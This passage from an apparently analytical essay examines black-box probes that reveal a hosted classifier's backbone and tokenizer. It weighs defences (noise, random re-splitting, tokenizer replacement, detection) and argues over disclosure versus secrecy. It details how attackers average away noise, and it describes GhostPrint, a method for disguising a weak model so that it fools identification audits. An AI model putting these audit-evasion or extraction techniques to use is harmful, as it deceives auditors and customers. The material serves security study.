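With σ = 0.5, detecting a split that changes *z* by 0.1 takes 450 requests for each of the two texts, so one probe uses up four and a half days of Fiddler's free allowance. The case pair differs by about 0.2 and takes 113 requests per text. The two endings of the cutoff probe differ by about 2.7, so they need only one request each. An honest customer would get the wrong label about 16% of the time for a review that should score 0.62, but almost never for one that should score 0.95.

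Wang and colleagues, whose *Caliber* defence adds noise of this kind, prove that no way of combining the answers beats averaging them in the worst case. Cutting the noise variance to a sixteenth therefore takes at least 16 repeats. In their copying experiment, the noise lowered the copy's accuracy from 60.5% to 50.0%. Averaging four answers per image raised it to 56.9%, eight to 59.2% and 16 to 60.4%. When the API returned only labels, the noise lowered their accuracy from 64.0% to 47.3%, and a majority vote over 64 repeats raised it to 63.1%.

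The provider can instead derive the noise from the input, so that a repeated request returns the same answer. In Wang and colleagues' test, sending each request 16 times then gave the copier no benefit (50.3%). The outsider can still average the answers to slightly different inputs, because each input gets its own noise. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes an existing attack that uses this method against noisy outputs.

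The effect of noise on tokenizer probes depends on what the provider derives the noise from. If the noise depends on the original string, the two strings in a collision pair get different noise and usually different scores, even when their tokens match. An outsider who didn't expect this would wrongly rule out the true tokenizer. If the noise depends on the token IDs, the defence helps the outsider. Strings with the same tokens still get identical scores, while strings with different tokens almost never do, so a tie becomes nearly conclusive evidence that the service treats the two strings as the same.

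*Caliber* proposes adding noise only for accounts that the provider suspects, which spares most customers. But testing four collision pairs takes only eight requests, which are unlikely to make a provider suspicious. Adding noise for every account would affect these tests, but it would also degrade results for every customer. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) warns that noise needs careful calibration to avoid making the service much less useful.

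### Changing how words split

The provider could randomly vary how the tokenizer splits words. *BPE-Dropout* (2019) randomly skips merges during training, usually with probability 0.1. *MaxMatch-Dropout* (2022) does the equivalent for WordPiece by randomly ignoring vocabulary entries, and reports that this can improve BERT. *BPE-Dropout* turns the randomness off after training, but a provider using it as a defence would leave it on.

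Randomly re-splitting words weakens split probes, because a word that the tokenizer normally keeps whole will sometimes arrive in pieces. The two strings in a collision pair still get the same average score, because uncased BERT lowercases both before splitting them. Cutoff probes also still work if the re-splitting is modest. If each of 300 copies of a one-token word has a 10% chance of splitting in two, the padding takes up about 320 to 340 tokens, which fits within the 510 available. The same number of copies of a word that normally takes two tokens still needs at least 600.

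A model loses accuracy on randomly split text if it hasn't trained on such splits. Zheng and colleagues found that finer splits reduce performance more. Llama 3.1 kept 87.7% of its performance with random splits, but 79.4% when they split everything into single characters. The loss is larger outside English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested three models in 27 languages. With random splits, Llama 3.1 8B lost an average of 23.7% of its performance, Qwen3 8B lost 11.4% and Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9%. The losses were larger in languages whose words already took more tokens, so the defence would reduce accuracy more for some customers than for others.

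Training can remove much of this loss. In Steger, Li and colleagues' *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026), random splits cut the accuracy of an ordinary one-billion-parameter Llama model by 29.8%. Fine-tuning on random splits made the model far more robust without lowering its accuracy on normal splits. Training on random splits and then serving the classifier with its normal tokenizer may therefore be a defence with fewer drawbacks. The classifier should react less to how a word splits, and customers would get stable scores, but collision pairs and cutoff probes would still work as before.

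**Replacing the tokenizer** protects against all three kinds of probe, because their results no longer match the backbone's public tokenizer. However, *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) cites evidence that a replacement needs extensive further pretraining to avoid a loss of quality. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) keeps the parent's merges and adds new ones. This also needs further pretraining, and it hides less because probes could still reveal a resemblance to the parent.

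Goddard and Fernandes Neto (2025), in *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, replace a model's tokenizer without retraining the model. They build a vector for each new token by combining the vectors of tokens both vocabularies share. Giving a Mistral model Llama 3's tokenizer lowered its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, only from 64.5% to 62.2%. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, accuracy fell from 55.9% to 14.6%, probably because the two tokenizers group digits differently. A sentiment classifier does little arithmetic, so it might lose less accuracy, but they didn't test one.

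A model that reads single bytes has no vocabulary of words for an attacker to find. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) converted a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model by cutting its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384 and training it further for about 1,430 GPU-hours. The converted model matched the original on four tests, scored four to six points lower on three others, and produced Chinese text at about a quarter of the original speed. A classifier with a 512-token window would fit only about 90 English words if it read bytes.

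A cutoff probe would show that a byte-level classifier counts bytes, which would narrow the list of candidate backbones if few byte-level ones were available. If the backbone was converted from a subword model, the classifier's scores might also depend on the original vocabulary, though nobody has tested this. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted OLMo models to byte-level models using less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget, partly by keeping the old token vectors. At each byte, their model adds the vector of the longest old token that ends there.

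A provider that publishes its own tokenizer also exposes the traces of training data described earlier. Removing rare tokens weakens those traces, but Tong and colleagues found that the tokenizer then produces longer sequences.

### More backbones and fewer requests

Averaging the scores of two backbones with different tokenizers can make strict elimination rule out both, as in the earlier example with BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, but cutoff probes can reveal the averaging. Suppose each model has room for 510 tokens of text, and a padding word is one token for the first model and two for the second. The gap between the scores for the two endings shrinks after 253 copies, when the ending no longer fits in the second model's input, and disappears after 506, when it no longer fits in the first's. Choosing one backbone at random for each request would be worse for the provider, because sending the same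 text repeatedly would return two distinct scores.

Rate limits do little against tests this small. *Let Them Steal* (2026) lists a related defence that makes the customer's computer solve a puzzle before each answer. If a puzzle took one second, the 900 requests for a split probe under heavy noise would take an attacker 15 minutes, while an honest customer with a million reviews would need more than 11 days of computing.

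Detection works best against cutoff probes, since few genuine reviews repeat one word 300 times. Split probes are harder to detect because they can look like ordinary reviews. *ADS-C* (2026) criticizes monitoring defences for assuming that attackers' inputs look unusual, and Wang and colleagues note that heavy honest use can resemble an attack. The surest defence against cutoff probes is a byte limit low enough that no accepted text can overflow the window. Splitting long texts into chunks and averaging their scores inconveniences customers less but closes the leak less completely.

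### Imitating another model

A provider could also try to make its service look like a different model. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) studies a provider that advertises a strong text generator but secretly serves a weaker one. The paper's method, GhostPrint, fine-tunes the weak model on the strong model's answers to the kinds of questions auditors ask. It also has the weak model write several answers to each question and trains it on those that best fool a copy of the auditor's test. The table shows how often three published identification tests accepted the imitation.

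| Weak model and its disguise | LLMmap | LLM-idiosyncrasies | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B as Gemma 7B | 95.0% | 58.5% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2 1.5B as Qwen2 7B | 76.0% | 71.3% | 40.0% |
| Phi-3 mini as Phi-3 medium | 80.0% | 64.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemma 2B as Qwen2 7B | 0.0% | 95.2% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2 1.5B as Gemma 7B | 6.0% | 96.7% | 6.7% |

LLMmap accepted the disguised Gemma 2B as Gemma 7B more often than it accepted the real Gemma 7B (92%). The disguised model still scored 38% on MMLU, compared with 59% for Gemma 7B. Imitating a model from another family almost never fooled LLMmap, which chooses among 52 models, but nearly always fooled LLM-idiosyncrasies, which chooses between two.

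Zhang, Li and Wang also analyse the limits of imitation. Fine-tuning of this kind adds a correction of rank *r* to a weight matrix, so it can adjust *r* independent directions. If the strong model's matrix has rank *k*₁ and the weak one's has rank *k*₂, the correction can't remove the whole difference when *r* < *k*₁ − *k*₂, and perfect imitation on every input is impossible. But an auditor's questions may vary in only a few directions, and a small correction can cover those.

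GhostPrint wouldn't work directly against tokenizer probes, because fine-tuning doesn't change the tokenizer. Uncased BERT, for example, lowercases its input, so it can't learn to distinguish two texts that differ only in capitalization, as RoBERTa can. The provider would have to add a component that uses the original text, such as a character count or noise computed from the string.

A provider could easily make RoBERTa respond like uncased BERT to the case and accent pairs by lowercasing the text and stripping accents. Cutoff probes may be the easiest to fool. The provider could count tokens with a decoy tokenizer and cut the text where the decoy reaches its limit. As long as the real model can read everything that remains, the outsider would measure the decoy's limit. A transplanted tokenizer would mislead all three kinds of probe. None of these disguises appears to have been tested, but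 they are simple enough that a match can't prove which backbone an uncooperative provider uses.

### Whether to keep the backbone secret

The case for secrecy is partly economic. Wu and colleagues describe trained models as valuable assets built through investment in data, computing and engineering knowledge. A provider may have tried ten backbones before finding the best one, and naming it would spare competitors that work. Secrecy also slows down an attacker who wants to copy a classifier with a frozen backbone, because the attacker must identify the backbone before copying the classifier in 769 queries.

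The best reply is that the delay is short. Without defences, a few dozen to a few hundred requests may identify the tokenizer, and common backbones are easy to guess. Naming the backbone also doesn't disclose the training reviews or the fine-tuned weights, where most of the provider's investment lies. *OTRO* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a different leak, in which an observer watches which parts of memory the tokenizer reads. Randomizing the layout of the tokenizer's tables "gives no real protection", because the observer can locate them with a few chosen inputs.

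The case for disclosure draws on Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Zhang and colleagues, who designed GhostPrint, apply the principle to audits, arguing that an audit is credible only if its methods are public, so its designers must assume that a dishonest provider knows them. By the same reasoning, a classifier's provider should assume that attackers know the backbone.

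Wu and colleagues' main result shows why this assumption is useful. A 2025 defence called TraintoDefend trained a network's neurons to have similar weights. Existing attacks failed to extract the protected networks within 48 hours, but only because nobody had yet designed an attack for this defence. Wu and colleagues found that it mainly disrupted the step that groups measurements by neuron. With a new grouping rule, recovery of the protected layer rose from 0% to 100% on all six networks they tested.

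Supporters of disclosure also argue that secrecy blocks audits. Du and colleagues warn that undocumented classifiers can hide biases and decision rules. Defences against tokenizer probes make audits even harder, because a customer checking a vendor's claim sends the same inputs as a competitor.

The strongest argument for keeping the backbone secret is that Kerckhoffs's principle assumes a key that is easy to keep secret and to replace, which a classifier lacks. Its fine-tuned weights are secret, but every answer reveals a little about them, and replacing them means retraining. If no design is fully secure once attackers know it, hiding the design has some value because it slows them down. Audits don't require public disclosure either, since a provider can name the backbone to customers and auditors under a confidentiality agreement.

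That reply justifies keeping the model's name out of public documents, but not relying on its secrecy. For example, a provider that freezes its backbone would do better to fine-tune it, which makes the 769-query attack much less accurate and usually improves the classifier too. Disclosing the name confidentially answers most of the objection about audits, although the auditor must still verify it. Running the named model alongside the service during an audit would be a stronger check than tokenizer probes, because a dishonest provider could manipulate the probes' results.
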